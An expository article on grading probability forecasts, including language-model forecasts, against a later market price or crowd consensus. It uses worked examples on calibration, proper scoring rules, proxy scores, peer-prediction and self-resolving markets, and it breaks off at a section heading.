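# Scoring probability forecasts against a later consensus or market price

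## Calibration, scoring rules and the wait for outcomes

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow or 0.02 for a coup this year. Meteorologists have issued and graded such forecasts for decades, and researchers now collect them from large language models. Evaluators ordinarily have to wait for the outcome before they can grade a forecast. To grade it sooner, they can compare it with the estimate that a crowd of forecasters or a betting market reaches some weeks later.

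In an invented example, someone asks a model on 2 March whether a certain trade treaty will be in force by 31 December, and the model answers 70%. That day, a market contract that pays a dollar if the answer is yes trades at 60 cents. A week later the price is 63 cents, then 58, then 66, and by 1 June it has reached 75. The problem is how to assess the 70% forecast in June, when nobody knows the outcome yet.

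We can judge very little about a single 70% forecast that a treaty will enter into force, even once the outcome is known in December. The forecast is compatible with either result, because it left a 30% chance of failure. It can be tested only alongside many similar forecasts.

### Calibration

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call a forecaster calibrated if the frequency of events matches the stated probabilities. If a model gave 0.70 on 200 questions, those forecasts were calibrated if 140 came true and overconfident if only 110 did. Formally, calibration means E[Y | p] = p, where p is the model's forecast, Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and E[Y | p] is the average outcome among events that received forecast p.

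The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against forecast probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. Since most forecasts take slightly different values, analysts usually sort them into bins first, and the choice of bins can change the diagram a great deal. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, using nine, ten and eleven equal bins, and got three drastically different diagrams. They propose an algorithm that chooses the bins from the data.

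Whatever algorithm is used, checking calibration still requires resolved outcomes. If the questions are independent, about 340 forecasts at 0.70 must resolve before a five-percentage-point error equals two standard errors, and this sample covers only one probability level.

Good calibration also doesn't show that a forecaster can tell one case from another. Suppose 30% of treaties of this kind enter into force on time. A forecaster who answers 0.30 for every one is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which treaties are more likely to be late. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes that the constant base-rate forecast is the only one that combines perfect calibration with no discrimination.

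### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a single number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two, (p − Y)², averaged over questions, and lower is better. The model's forecast of 0.70 will score 0.09 if the treaty enters into force and 0.49 if it does not. An uninformative forecast of 0.50 scores 0.25 either way.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Some authors drop the minus sign, so that higher is better. The same 0.70 forecast scores about 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most near certainty. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the logarithmic score by about 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of zero for something that then happens gets an infinite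 logarithmic score, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1.

Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly what it believes. Many natural-looking rules are not strictly proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the help page of a public forecasting site, describes a rule that gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to the correct outcome. Someone predicting whether a fair die will land on six should believe the probability is 1/6, or about 17%. Under this rule, reporting 17% scores 0.72 on average and reporting 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the logarithmic score, the honest 17% has the lower expected penalty, at 0.45 compared with 0.54 for the 5%.

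For the Brier score a little algebra gives the same guarantee. If an event has true probability t, the expected score of a forecast p is

(p − t)² + t(1 − t).

The forecaster cannot control the second term, and the first is zero only when p = t. With t = 0.7, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21, while forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 both have an expected score of 0.25. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting dishonestly.

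A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to the true probability, but proper rules can disagree about how to rank forecasts that miss it. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with a true probability of 0.7 and forecasts of 0.79 and 0.60. The Brier score prefers 0.79 because it is closer to 0.7, while the logarithmic score slightly prefers 0.60. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many outcomes. Any claim that one model forecasts better than another therefore depends on the choice of rule.

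### What a good score is made of

The identity above also splits a whole record of forecasts into parts. Group the questions by forecast, and let f be the share of events that happened in each group. The average Brier score within a group is (p − f)² + f(1 − f), as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives step by step. Averaging over groups, with b for the overall share of events that happened, gives

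Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term measures miscalibration. The second measures discrimination, and it lowers the score because the forecaster has successfully told groups apart when their frequencies lie far from the base rate. The last term is the score a constant base-rate forecast would get. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), which traces the split to work by Murphy in 1973, treats a forecast as useful if it scores below that.

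Suppose three forecasters answer the same 200 questions, of which 60 resolve yes. The first gives every question the base rate, 30%. The second sorts the questions into 150 unlikely ones, of which 15 resolve yes, and 50 likely ones, of which 45 do, and forecasts 10% for the first group and 90% for the second. The third sorts them the same way but is overconfident, so the forecasts are closer to 0% and 100%.

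| Forecaster | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.30 on all 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Calibrated sorter | 0.10 on 150, 0.90 on 50 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| Overconfident sorter | 0.02 on 150, 0.98 on 50 | 0.006 | 0.120 | 0.096 | 0.409 |

The overconfident sorter's Brier score is only slightly worse, but anyone who used its forecast of 0.02 to price insurance, for example, would underestimate the risk by a factor of five. For this reason, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) report a separate measure of calibration alongside the Brier score in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*.

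The opposite mistake is to judge forecasts by calibration alone. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a question about each one's chances of becoming pope. Giving every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred wins. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. These forecasts look poorly calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true and none of the 0.5% forecasts did. But their Brier score is better (lower), at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

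### What a market price is

All of these calculations need Y, which in June does not exist. The evaluator does have the price.

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. On Kalshi, an American exchange, a buyer who pays 25 cents stands to gain 75, and breaks even on average if the event has a 25% chance. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) describes the exchange's prices as a continuously updated benchmark for economic expectations. A crowd forecast produces a similar number without money changing hands. Metaculus, for example, takes the median of its users' forecasts and gives recent ones more weight.

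*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) gives one set of conditions under which a market price equals the average of traders' probabilities. The conditions are that traders have logarithmic utility, a standard model of caution about risk, and that their wealth is unrelated to their beliefs. Each trader then buys or sells in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, so purchases balance sales only when the price equals the average belief. If richer traders hold different views from poorer ones, the price becomes an average weighted by wealth.

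As the economist Charles Manski had pointed out, the price can differ from the mean belief under other assumptions. If traders ignore risk and stake everything they own, then at a price of 33 cents each dollar buys twice as many contracts as it can back for a seller. There must then be twice as many sellers as buyers for the market to clear, so the price is at the 67th percentile of beliefs instead of the mean. Wolfers and Zitzewitz accept the arithmetic but regard the case as extreme. With moderately spread beliefs and more ordinary attitudes to risk, they found that the price and the mean belief typically differ by less than a percentage point.

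A price is approximately the average of traders' beliefs. That average can be wrong, and no theorem about how they trade can rule that out.

A price has to match the truth only when the question resolves, because the contract is then worth either a dollar or nothing and the price must become 1 or 0. Before then it is an estimate, and it improves only if news arrives. Suppose the treaty depends on a single parliamentary vote in late November. The price could drift between 0.6 and 0.75 all autumn and then jump within an hour. In that case, the October price might reflect little more information than the one from March.

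In symbols, the example runs as follows.

| Date | What happens | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The model gives its forecast | p | 0.70 |
| 2 March | The market trades at the earlier price | q0 | 0.60 |
| 1 June | The evaluator reads off the later price | q1 | 0.75 |
| 31 December | The question resolves | Y | 1 or 0, unknown in June |

The reference is the crowd forecast or market price that supplies q0 and q1. A score that uses q1 in place of the outcome Y is provisional, and the final score replaces it once Y is known.

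### Why evaluators do not simply wait

Some questions take longer to resolve than people are willing to wait. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030, and describe an intelligence agency that wants to hire good forecasters before enough of their predictions have come due. They also note a less obvious problem with elections. An aggregator can improve a crowd forecast by giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters, but if all fifty American states vote on the same day, there are no early results to identify them.

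A language model may be withdrawn or replaced before the events it forecast have resolved. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compares a range of systems but could not include a set published earlier that year, because the interfaces those systems relied on had been withdrawn. A score that arrives after a model has been replaced is only of historical interest. It is also hard to compare fairly with the next model's score. Wang and colleagues observe that live benchmarks from different periods use different questions, and the Brier score depends heavily on the questions. For example, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.25 on coin flips and 0.09 on events with a 10% chance.

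The main alternative to early scoring is to ask about past events. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers pick events that happened after the model's training data ends and grade the answers at once. This has the advantage of using real outcomes, but the answers may have leaked into the training data anyway. Even a clean set of questions expires once developers train models on later data, so Wang and colleagues supplemented their collection of 287 questions, posed as of 1 July 2026, with a procedure for generating more. Past questions also cannot settle whether a model's forecasts about the treaty, or any other unresolved event, deserve trust. For those forecasts, some evaluators use a later consensus or market price. ForecastBench, a continuing benchmark of language models, has scored unresolved questions this way.

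### What a score against q1 could show

An evaluator might want the June score to rank forecasters correctly. Suppose a rival model gave the treaty a probability of 0.55. Against a price of 0.75, the 0.70 forecast scores better, but if the treaty then fails, the rival will have the better Brier score. One such reversal doesn't show which forecaster is better, since a good forecaster loses on many single questions. The ranking can still be correct over a large set of questions if the price is too high about as often as it is too low, and Witkowski and colleagues based their scoring method on a condition of that kind.

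Agreement with a market price can be evidence of a model's calibration only to the extent that there is reason to think the price itself is calibrated. Suppose the model and the market both give a probability of 0.80 on each of 200 questions, and 120 of the events eventually happen. The model matches the market perfectly, but its forecasts are 20 percentage points too high on average. If the market made the same mistake on every question, adding more questions would not reveal the error before the outcomes were known.

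A model's forecast may also simply be the market's. A model that can search the web might find the 60-cent price on 2 March and return 0.60, and its score would reflect the traders' work. Human forecasters could also earn a decent score by copying the crowd forecast, so Metaculus hides it during the opening period of many tournament questions. Wang and colleagues discard pages from known prediction-market sites before their models can read them, though a news article that quotes the odds would presumably still get through.

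## Scoring a forecast by its distance from a later price

On 1 June the treaty contract trades at 75 cents, and the simplest way to grade the model's 70% is to measure how far it lies from that price. Witkowski and colleagues do this with the Brier score's formula, putting the reference where the outcome would go and reversing the scale so that higher is better:

score = 1 − (p − q1)².

The forecast of 0.70 scores 0.9975 and the rival's 0.55 scores 0.96. Both scores are high because a price of 0.75 is closer to most sensible forecasts than an outcome of 0 or 1 would be. Only the difference between the scores is evidence of which forecaster is better.

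### When the rule rewards the true probability

Take an event whose true probability is t on the day of the forecast. By 1 June the price could have moved to many different places, depending on the news and on traders' mistakes. Let m be the average of those possible prices and v their variance. The expected squared distance between a forecast p and the price is then

(p − m)² + v.

The forecaster cannot change v, so the best forecast is p = m. If m equals t for every event, the reference is unbiased, and reporting t gives the best expected score. If m differs from t for some event, a forecaster does better on that event by reporting m than by reporting t. The quadratic rule is therefore strictly proper exactly when the reference is unbiased, which is the central theorem of Witkowski and colleagues' paper. The proof assumes that the forecaster cannot move the reference. This assumption fails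 if, for example, the forecaster's own answer makes up half of a crowd average, which halves the distance between the two.

An unbiased reference can still be far from t on any given question. Suppose a parliamentary committee will vote on the treaty in May and has a 75% chance of approving it. The June price will be 0.90 after approval and 0.10 after rejection. The expected June price is therefore 0.70, so the reference is unbiased for an event with t = 0.70, although the June price will never be 0.70.

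The same example shows why the distance has to be squared. With the absolute distance |p − q1|, an honest forecast of 0.70 is on average 0.30 away from the June price, while a forecast of 0.90 is 0.20 away. The expected absolute distance is smallest at the median of the possible prices, which is 0.90 here, because the more likely result of the vote outweighs the less likely one however large the error on the unlikely side. Squaring the distance gives the honest forecast the lower expected penalty, 0.12 compared with 0.16 for the 0.90. Absolute distance would be proper if the median of the reference always equaled t, but there is little reason to expect that because news about yes/no events tends to be lopsided.

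The logarithmic score also has a version for an unresolved question. It averages the penalties for the two possible outcomes, using the price as the weight on yes:

−q1 ln p − (1 − q1) ln(1 − p).

This quantity is the cross-entropy between the reference and the forecast. It is linear in q1, so its expected value depends only on m, and it is also proper when the reference is unbiased.

### From the provisional score to the final one

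Even with a proper rule, an evaluator still needs to know whether the forecaster who is ahead in June will also be ahead once the outcomes are in. The squared error splits as follows:

(p − Y)² = (p − q1)² + (q1 − Y)² + 2(p − q1)(q1 − Y).

If the treaty enters into force, the model's final penalty of 0.09 is made up of 0.0025 for its distance from the price, 0.0625 for the price's own error and 0.025 for the last term. The price's own error is the same for every forecaster, so it cannot affect a ranking. The last term can. It averages to zero if the reference is sufficient, meaning that the model's forecast adds nothing to what the price already implies about the outcome, but a correct ranking requires less than that. For two forecasts a and b, subtracting one expansion from the other gives

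(a − Y)² − (b − Y)² = (a − q1)² − (b − q1)² + 2(a − b)(q1 − Y).

Scoring against the later price q1 gives the same expected ranking of two forecasters as scoring against the outcome Y if the product (a − b)(q1 − Y) averages zero, meaning that the price's errors are unrelated to the direction in which the forecasts a and b differ. This holds for an unbiased reference if the forecasts carry no information about the outcome or the later price beyond the true probability t. Among events with true probability t, q1 and Y then both average t whatever a and b are, so the product averages zero.

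The condition fails when one forecaster knows something that the market never learns. Suppose half of all treaties have a 90% chance of entering into force and half have a 50% chance, but traders cannot tell them apart and price every one at 0.70. That price is right on average, but too low for half the treaties and too high for the rest. A forecaster who copies it has a squared distance of zero from it, while an expert who can tell the treaties apart, and correctly says 0.90 or 0.50, has a squared distance of 0.04. Distance from the price therefore ranks the copier ahead of the expert, but the expert has the better average Brier score once the outcomes are known, 0.17 against 0.21.

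### How many questions a comparison needs

Given an unbiased reference, scoring against it can need far fewer questions than scoring against outcomes. Suppose one forecaster says 0.6 and another says 0.7 on a long run of independent questions, and the true probability is always 0.7. With outcomes, the difference between their Brier scores on one question is

(0.6 − Y)² − (0.7 − Y)² = 0.2Y − 0.13.

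The difference in score averages 0.01 in favour of the better forecaster, but on a single question it is either 0.07 or −0.13, with a standard deviation of about 0.092. The average difference reaches two standard errors only after about 336 questions. With 16 questions, the better forecaster scores better only about two times in three.

Replacing Y with an unbiased reference whose standard deviation is 0.1 leaves the average difference at 0.01. The standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so 16 questions are enough.

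| Scored against | Average advantage of the 0.7 forecaster | Standard deviation per question | Questions needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.01 | 0.092 | 336 |
| Unbiased reference | 0.01 | 0.02 | 16 |
| Reference 0.05 too low | 0 | 0.02 | No number is enough |
| Reference 0.10 too low | −0.01 | 0.02 | 16, in favour of the wrong forecaster |

The quadratic rule favours whichever forecast is closer to the reference's average, so the ranking flips when that average crosses the midpoint between the two forecasts, here 0.65. Good forecasters who differ only slightly are the hardest to rank. If they said 0.69 and 0.70, a bias of just over half a percentage point could reverse their ranking. When the reference is biased enough to do this, adding more questions only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

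The figure of 16 also depends on the price errors being unrelated across questions. If a government falls in May and the prices of forty treaties drop together, those forty questions provide much less evidence than forty unrelated questions would.

Still, this method could greatly reduce the number of questions and the time needed to identify good forecasters. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament run for the American intelligence community, writes in *the forecasting proficiency test* that separating consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes about 100 questions, and that the project needed nine months to collect them. Holzmann (2021), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, proves a more general version of the result, showing that suitable references reduce the variance of the difference between two forecasters' scores, which makes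 a real difference easier to detect.

### The same problem in finance

Holzmann was motivated by financial forecasts of quantities that are never observed. A volatility model, for example, predicts the variance of tomorrow's return on a share, but analysts will see only one return, not the variance it came from. They therefore use substitutes, such as the squared daily return. If returns average zero, the squared return is an unbiased but very noisy reference for the variance.

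*Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies* (Patton, 2011) showed that several widely used measures of error distort comparisons made with such substitutes, and derived the necessary and sufficient conditions for a measure to rank forecasts correctly despite the noise. Squared error on the variance meets these conditions, but absolute error does not, for the same reason as in the treaty example. If returns follow a normal distribution, the median squared return is about 45% of the variance, so a model would get the lowest absolute error by forecasting less than half of the true variance.

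Patton's conditions protect against noise but not bias. Nagata and Oya (2012), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic*, argue that the substitute most analysts use, a variance computed from many returns within the day, is probably biased. Reschenhofer, Stark and Mangat (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, add that two measures can satisfy the conditions and still rank the same forecasts in contradictory ways. Two proper scoring rules for yes/no events can also rank the same forecasts differently.

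### The Good Judgment experiment

Data are needed to show how biased a real reference is and how much that bias affects the ranking of forecasters. Witkowski and colleagues studied the effect on rankings using the third year of the Good Judgment Project, whose questions opened from August 2013 and were due to close by June 2014. One question was whether Angela Merkel would win the next election for German chancellor. The raw data contained more than 48,000 forecasts by 515 people on 100 questions. The researchers dropped two very short questions and averaged each person's forecasts over a question's first seven days, which left 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions.

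They had no market price, so they built a reference from the forecasters' own answers. If x is the average forecast on a question, the reference is

x² / (x² + (1 − x)²).

This "extremized mean" pushes the average away from 0.5, so that 0.70 becomes 0.84. The adjustment is made because people often hold different pieces of evidence, and averaging their probabilities understates the strength of that evidence combined. Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both kinds of coin equally likely. Two people each flip it once in private, see heads, and give a 0.68 chance of heads on the next flip. Someone who had seen both flips would say 0.76. The right amount of adjustment depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, and the researchers took theirs from earlier seasons of the tournament.

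They then looked at 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they drew 30 questions at random and used the outcomes to name a winner. They then drew a second set of 1 to 30 questions from the pair's remaining common questions and named a winner twice, once using outcomes and once using only the extremized mean. They repeated the draws many times and counted how often each method agreed with the winner on the first set.

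With 30 questions in the second set, scoring against the extremized mean gave the same winner as the first set's outcomes 65% of the time. But the winner on the first set was not always the better forecaster, because luck strongly affects scores on 30 questions. To allow for this, Witkowski and colleagues measured how often two separate sets of 30, both scored with outcomes, had the same winner, and found that they did 71% of the time. If each set identifies the better forecaster with probability c, and the two sets err independently, they agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², so 71% agreement implies c = 0.82. By the same reasoning, 65% agreement implies that scoring against the extremized mean identifies the better forecaster with probability 0.73.

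Witkowski and colleagues point out that 0.73 is about 89% of 0.82. That comparison is somewhat generous, because a coin toss would pick the better forecaster half the time. Scoring against the reference gave about 72% of the improvement over chance that scoring against outcomes gave.

The results for smaller sets fit the theory well. With up to four questions, the extremized mean did slightly better than outcomes, presumably because it was less noisy. From five questions on, it improved more slowly and seemed to level off below the ceiling for outcomes, which the researchers take as a sign of bias. The large advantage in the 0.6 and 0.7 example did not appear beyond those first few questions.

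When the researchers computed the provisional scores on the same questions that would later decide the winner, agreement rose from 65% to 71%, equal to what they got from outcomes on 30 other questions. This matters for weighting a live crowd, because a forecaster's distance from the crowd on the current questions was as good a guide to the final scores on those questions as a 30-question track record.

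These numbers warrant some caution because the 210 pairs could come from as few as 21 people, and anyone who answered 60 of the 98 questions was an unusually active forecaster. The reference also came from the crowd's answers to the same questions, not from a price months later. A later price would contain more news, but the experiment did not test whether that would improve the ranking.

### Later tests on human forecasters

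Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho ran a separate test, described it in a talk, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, and published it in *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (2023). They asked the same questions in five waves, three weeks apart. The questions were mostly about the American economy, politics and Covid-19 in November 2020. Most of the analysis covers the 175 of 406 participants who took part in every wave.

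Their main measure was an expected Brier score, which computes the Brier score a forecast would get under each possible outcome and weights each result by the crowd's probability for that outcome. For a yes/no question, on the scale from 0 to 1, this works out at

(p − q1)² + q1(1 − q1).

The second part is the crowd's uncertainty, which is the same for everyone. So among people who answered the same questions at the same time, the expected Brier score and the squared distance produce the same ranking.

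Forecasters' average expected scores correlated at 0.66 with their average Brier scores, which were calculated once the outcomes were known. For individual forecasts, the correlation was 0.56. The two scores differ partly because some bold forecasts turned out to be right. A forecast of 100% on the correct answer gets a perfect Brier score, but it gets a poor expected score if the crowd was undecided.

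The researchers also split 11 of the questions into a group of five and a group of six in all 462 possible ways. Expected scores on one group predicted Brier scores on the other almost as well as Brier scores on the first group did. This is a harder test than the 0.66 correlation because it uses different questions for the prediction and the check. But the sample is still small, since every split uses the same 11 questions, most of which settled in the same few weeks.

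When Himmelstein and colleagues used the scores to select forecasters, the top-ranked forecaster was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. The same person ranked first in every round, so they also drew forecasters at random from the top 50, and concluded that the benefit was not due to one person's luck. Most of the benefit came from excluding forecasters who made large errors. Selecting top scorers did not make the crowd as a whole more accurate.

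Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, did find such an improvement. They used 14 sets of human forecasts, each with 50 to 122 yes/no questions, and compared five ways of scoring forecasters without using outcomes, including the extremized-mean rule. For each question they averaged the answers of the top tenth of forecasters, or the top ten if that was more. These averages were consistently more accurate than four standard ways of combining everybody's forecasts, and the choice of score made no significant difference. Their sets had many more questions than Himmelstein and colleagues' did, and some of their crowds were much larger, which may explain the different result.

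Both groups of researchers worked with human crowds in which careless answers were common. Comparing two strong language models is closer to the case of 0.69 against 0.70, where a score that is good at spotting careless people may be of little use.

### Correcting for a reference with known errors

If an evaluator knows how a reference goes wrong, it may be possible to correct the score. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, do this for a reference z that simply says yes or no. It has two error rates: e1, the share of events that happen for which z says no, and e0, the share of events that do not happen for which z says yes. Their method is equivalent to replacing z with a corrected signal,

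(z − e0) / (1 − e0 − e1).

Suppose the reference signal z is no for 20% of the events that happen and yes for 10% of those that do not. The corrected signal is then 1.29 for a yes and −0.14 for a no, which averages exactly 1 among events that happen and 0 among those that do not. The evaluator multiplies the penalty for "the event happened" by the corrected signal, multiplies the other penalty by one minus that signal, and adds the results. A forecast of 0.70 gets a penalty of −0.024 when z is yes and 0.547 when it is no. These individual penalties look odd, but they average 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, which are the ordinary Brier scores.

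The correction removes the bias but amplifies the noise. If both error rates were 45%, a yes would count as 5.5 and a no as −4.5, and the noise would average out only over a very large number of questions. If the two rates add up to 100%, the reference carries no information and the formula divides by zero.

An evaluator without outcomes doesn't usually know the error rates. Liu and Chen estimate them from how often forecasters agree with each other. To get yes/no signals from probabilities, they draw a yes with the probability that the forecaster stated. They then count how often one signal says yes, how often two signals on the same question both say yes, and how often three do. If s is the share of events that happen, these three frequencies should be

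s(1 − e1) + (1 − s)e0,

s(1 − e1)² + (1 − s)e0²,

s(1 − e1)³ + (1 − s)e0³.

Three equations determine the three unknowns, apart from one ambiguity. A crowd that swapped yes and no on every question would produce the same frequencies as an honest crowd in a world where all the outcomes were reversed. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator must know from an outside source whether more or less than half of the events happen.

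The squares and cubes are valid only if forecasters' mistakes are independent given the outcome. The method also assumes that questions are similar enough for the same error rates to apply to all of them. Forecasters who read the same news are unlikely to make independent mistakes. If a misleading article persuades half the crowd, their agreement rises and the method overestimates their accuracy. Liu and Chen's results are consistent with this. They tested the estimates on seven sets of human judgements with known answers, on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, and no estimated error rate was higher than the true one. For skin lesions, the true rates were 29% and 43%, and the estimates were 13% and 29%.

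The resulting scores still helped tell participants apart. In Liu and Chen's tests, including one with more than 1,000 people and over 100 geopolitical questions, the scores came close to participants' true average Brier scores. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used the method to weight forecasts of whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. It warns that without outcomes the project could not claim much about whether it had found the real experts.

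### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Traders in the treaty market make or lose money depending on what happens in December, so they have a reason to care about the outcome whatever anyone else thinks. Some questions will never have such a market because the outcome is a century away or can't be observed, such as the effect of a policy nobody adopted. Researchers have tried to get honest forecasts on these questions by paying people based on one another's answers.

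A distance rule that uses the crowd's own average as its reference can reward forecasters for agreeing on something uninformative. If they all say 0.5 to every question, they all get a perfect score. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives a milder example, in which two people earn a reward if they put the same label on a picture. One recognises an Iberian lynx but does better to write "lynx", because the other probably won't know the species.

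*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method intended to make another group's forecast worth predicting. The organiser randomly divides forecasters into groups and takes the median forecast in each. Each group earns more the closer its median is to that of another group. A single unusual forecast hardly moves a median, and collusion is harder across groups than between two people. The method depends on everyone expecting the other group to aim at the truth. If they do, according to the newsletter post *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the most accurate answer is the natural one for strangers to coordinate on. But if they expect the other group to repeat the conventional view, that view is the better guess.

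Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten forecasting questions that could later be checked. One group earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and another for predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. In a second study, forecasters used the method to estimate how various policies would affect deaths from Covid-19.

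Lehmann points out that the first study did not test the method as proposed, in which two groups of ordinary participants predict each other. Participants instead predicted a separate team of superforecasters, whose answers they could reasonably assume were close to the truth. The experiment is good evidence that people try to be accurate when predicting a trusted expert panel, but much weaker evidence about two groups that have only each other to predict. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, nevertheless proposes reciprocal scoring for long-range risks, where the top forecasters would predict each other's judgements.

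### Markets that settle on their own last report

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a different reference, the forecast of someone who has seen everybody else's. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and give a probability. After each report the market closes with some small fixed chance, so nobody knows who will be last. The final report r then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who changed the market's probability from x to p receives

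r ln(p / x) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p) / (1 − x)).

The score is the improvement in cross-entropy over the previous report, measured against the final report. Someone who moves the treaty's probability from 0.60 to 0.70 gains 0.044 if the final report is 0.75 and loses 0.023 if it is 0.60. Repeating the previous report earns zero. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead, because too few people report after them for the final report to be a fair benchmark.

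The flat fee addresses an incentive that does not arise when forecasts are scored against real outcomes. The final forecaster sees the earlier reports and learns from them, so an earlier forecaster can try to influence the final report, which determines the earlier forecaster's payment. Cross-entropy makes this worthwhile because it pays more for confident agreement than for uncertain agreement. Two people who both say 0.9 score −0.33 each, while two who both say 0.5 score −0.69 each. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate to try to pull the final report towards certainty. Hiding the earlier forecaster's report from the final forecaster would remove this incentive but create another, to hedge towards what everyone believed at the start.

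Srinivasan and colleagues show that any one report has less influence as more people with evidence of their own arrive, and they give a formula for how many are needed to keep that influence small. If each person's private evidence favors the correct outcome 70% of the time, 45 later forecasters are enough to guarantee that a report shifts the expected final forecast by less than one percentage point from the reporter's honest belief. If the evidence is right 60% of the time, the same guarantee requires 149. These are worst-case figures, but they suggest that the design needs many informed people.

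The proof that honest reporting is in everyone's interest rests on five assumptions. First, forecasters are perfectly rational and indifferent to risk. Second, they all start from the same beliefs and know that they do. Third, different evidence always leads to different probabilities, so later forecasters can work out from a report what its author knew. Fourth, each person's evidence is independent of the others' once the outcome is given. Fifth, everyone's evidence is at least somewhat informative and nobody's is close to conclusive. Srinivasan and colleagues note that theory about ordinary prediction markets also uses all but the last of these. But a self-resolving market, unlike an ordinary one, never checks the price against the outcome, so if every forecaster has read the same mistaken report, the market pays the earlier ones for agreeing with the last.

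The design also partly discourages uninformative agreement. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous report and the scored forecasters earn nothing, which is less than they would expect to earn if they were all honest. Repeating the same number is still an equilibrium, because no one gains by being the only person to deviate.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the market on people, and call such tests the most important next step. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding forecasts without using outcomes and found the evidence for them generally sparse and weak, partly because most are so complicated that participants cannot see how an honest answer would earn them more. The simple distance rule is an exception. Lehmann cites an experiment on low-probability events in which paying people by their distance from a combined forecast improved accuracy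 about as much as paying them by the Brier score.

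## Scoring whether the price moves toward the forecast

Someone who copied the treaty contract's March price of 0.60 would have a squared distance of only 0.0225 from the June price of 0.75, despite knowing nothing that traders did not. To find out what a model contributed, an evaluator can subtract the model's squared distance from that of the earlier price:

gain = (q0 − q1)² − (p − q1)².

The model's forecast of 0.70 has a squared distance of 0.0025 from the later price, so its gain is 0.02. The rival's forecast of 0.55 has a gain of −0.0175, because it was below the market price and the price then rose.

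Let d = p − q0 be the model's disagreement with the earlier price and, from here on, let m = q1 − q0 be the price's later move. The formula then simplifies to

gain = d(2m − d).

The gain is positive only if the price moves more than halfway to the model's forecast. Suppose the price is 0.40 and the model's forecast is 0.60. The gain is −0.02 if the price later reaches 0.45, zero if it reaches 0.50, and +0.02 if it reaches 0.55.

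A model that copies the price has d = 0 and scores exactly zero however the price moves. A model whose departures from the price are unrelated to the later moves does worse, because the product of d and m averages zero and the model loses d² on average. Random departures of ten percentage points in either direction therefore lower the average score by 0.01 per question.

When models answer the same questions at the same time, ranking them by gain is the same as ranking them by distance from the later price, because the term (q0 − q1)² is the same for all of them. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) makes this argument for scores against outcomes, and confirms on 25 rounds of ForecastBench that ranking models by their improvement over the price reproduces the Brier ranking exactly. The two rankings can differ if models answer different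 questions, but only because the earlier price was further from the later price on some questions than on others. The gain does add a meaningful zero, since a model with a negative gain would have scored better by copying the earlier price.

### The gain as a trader's profit

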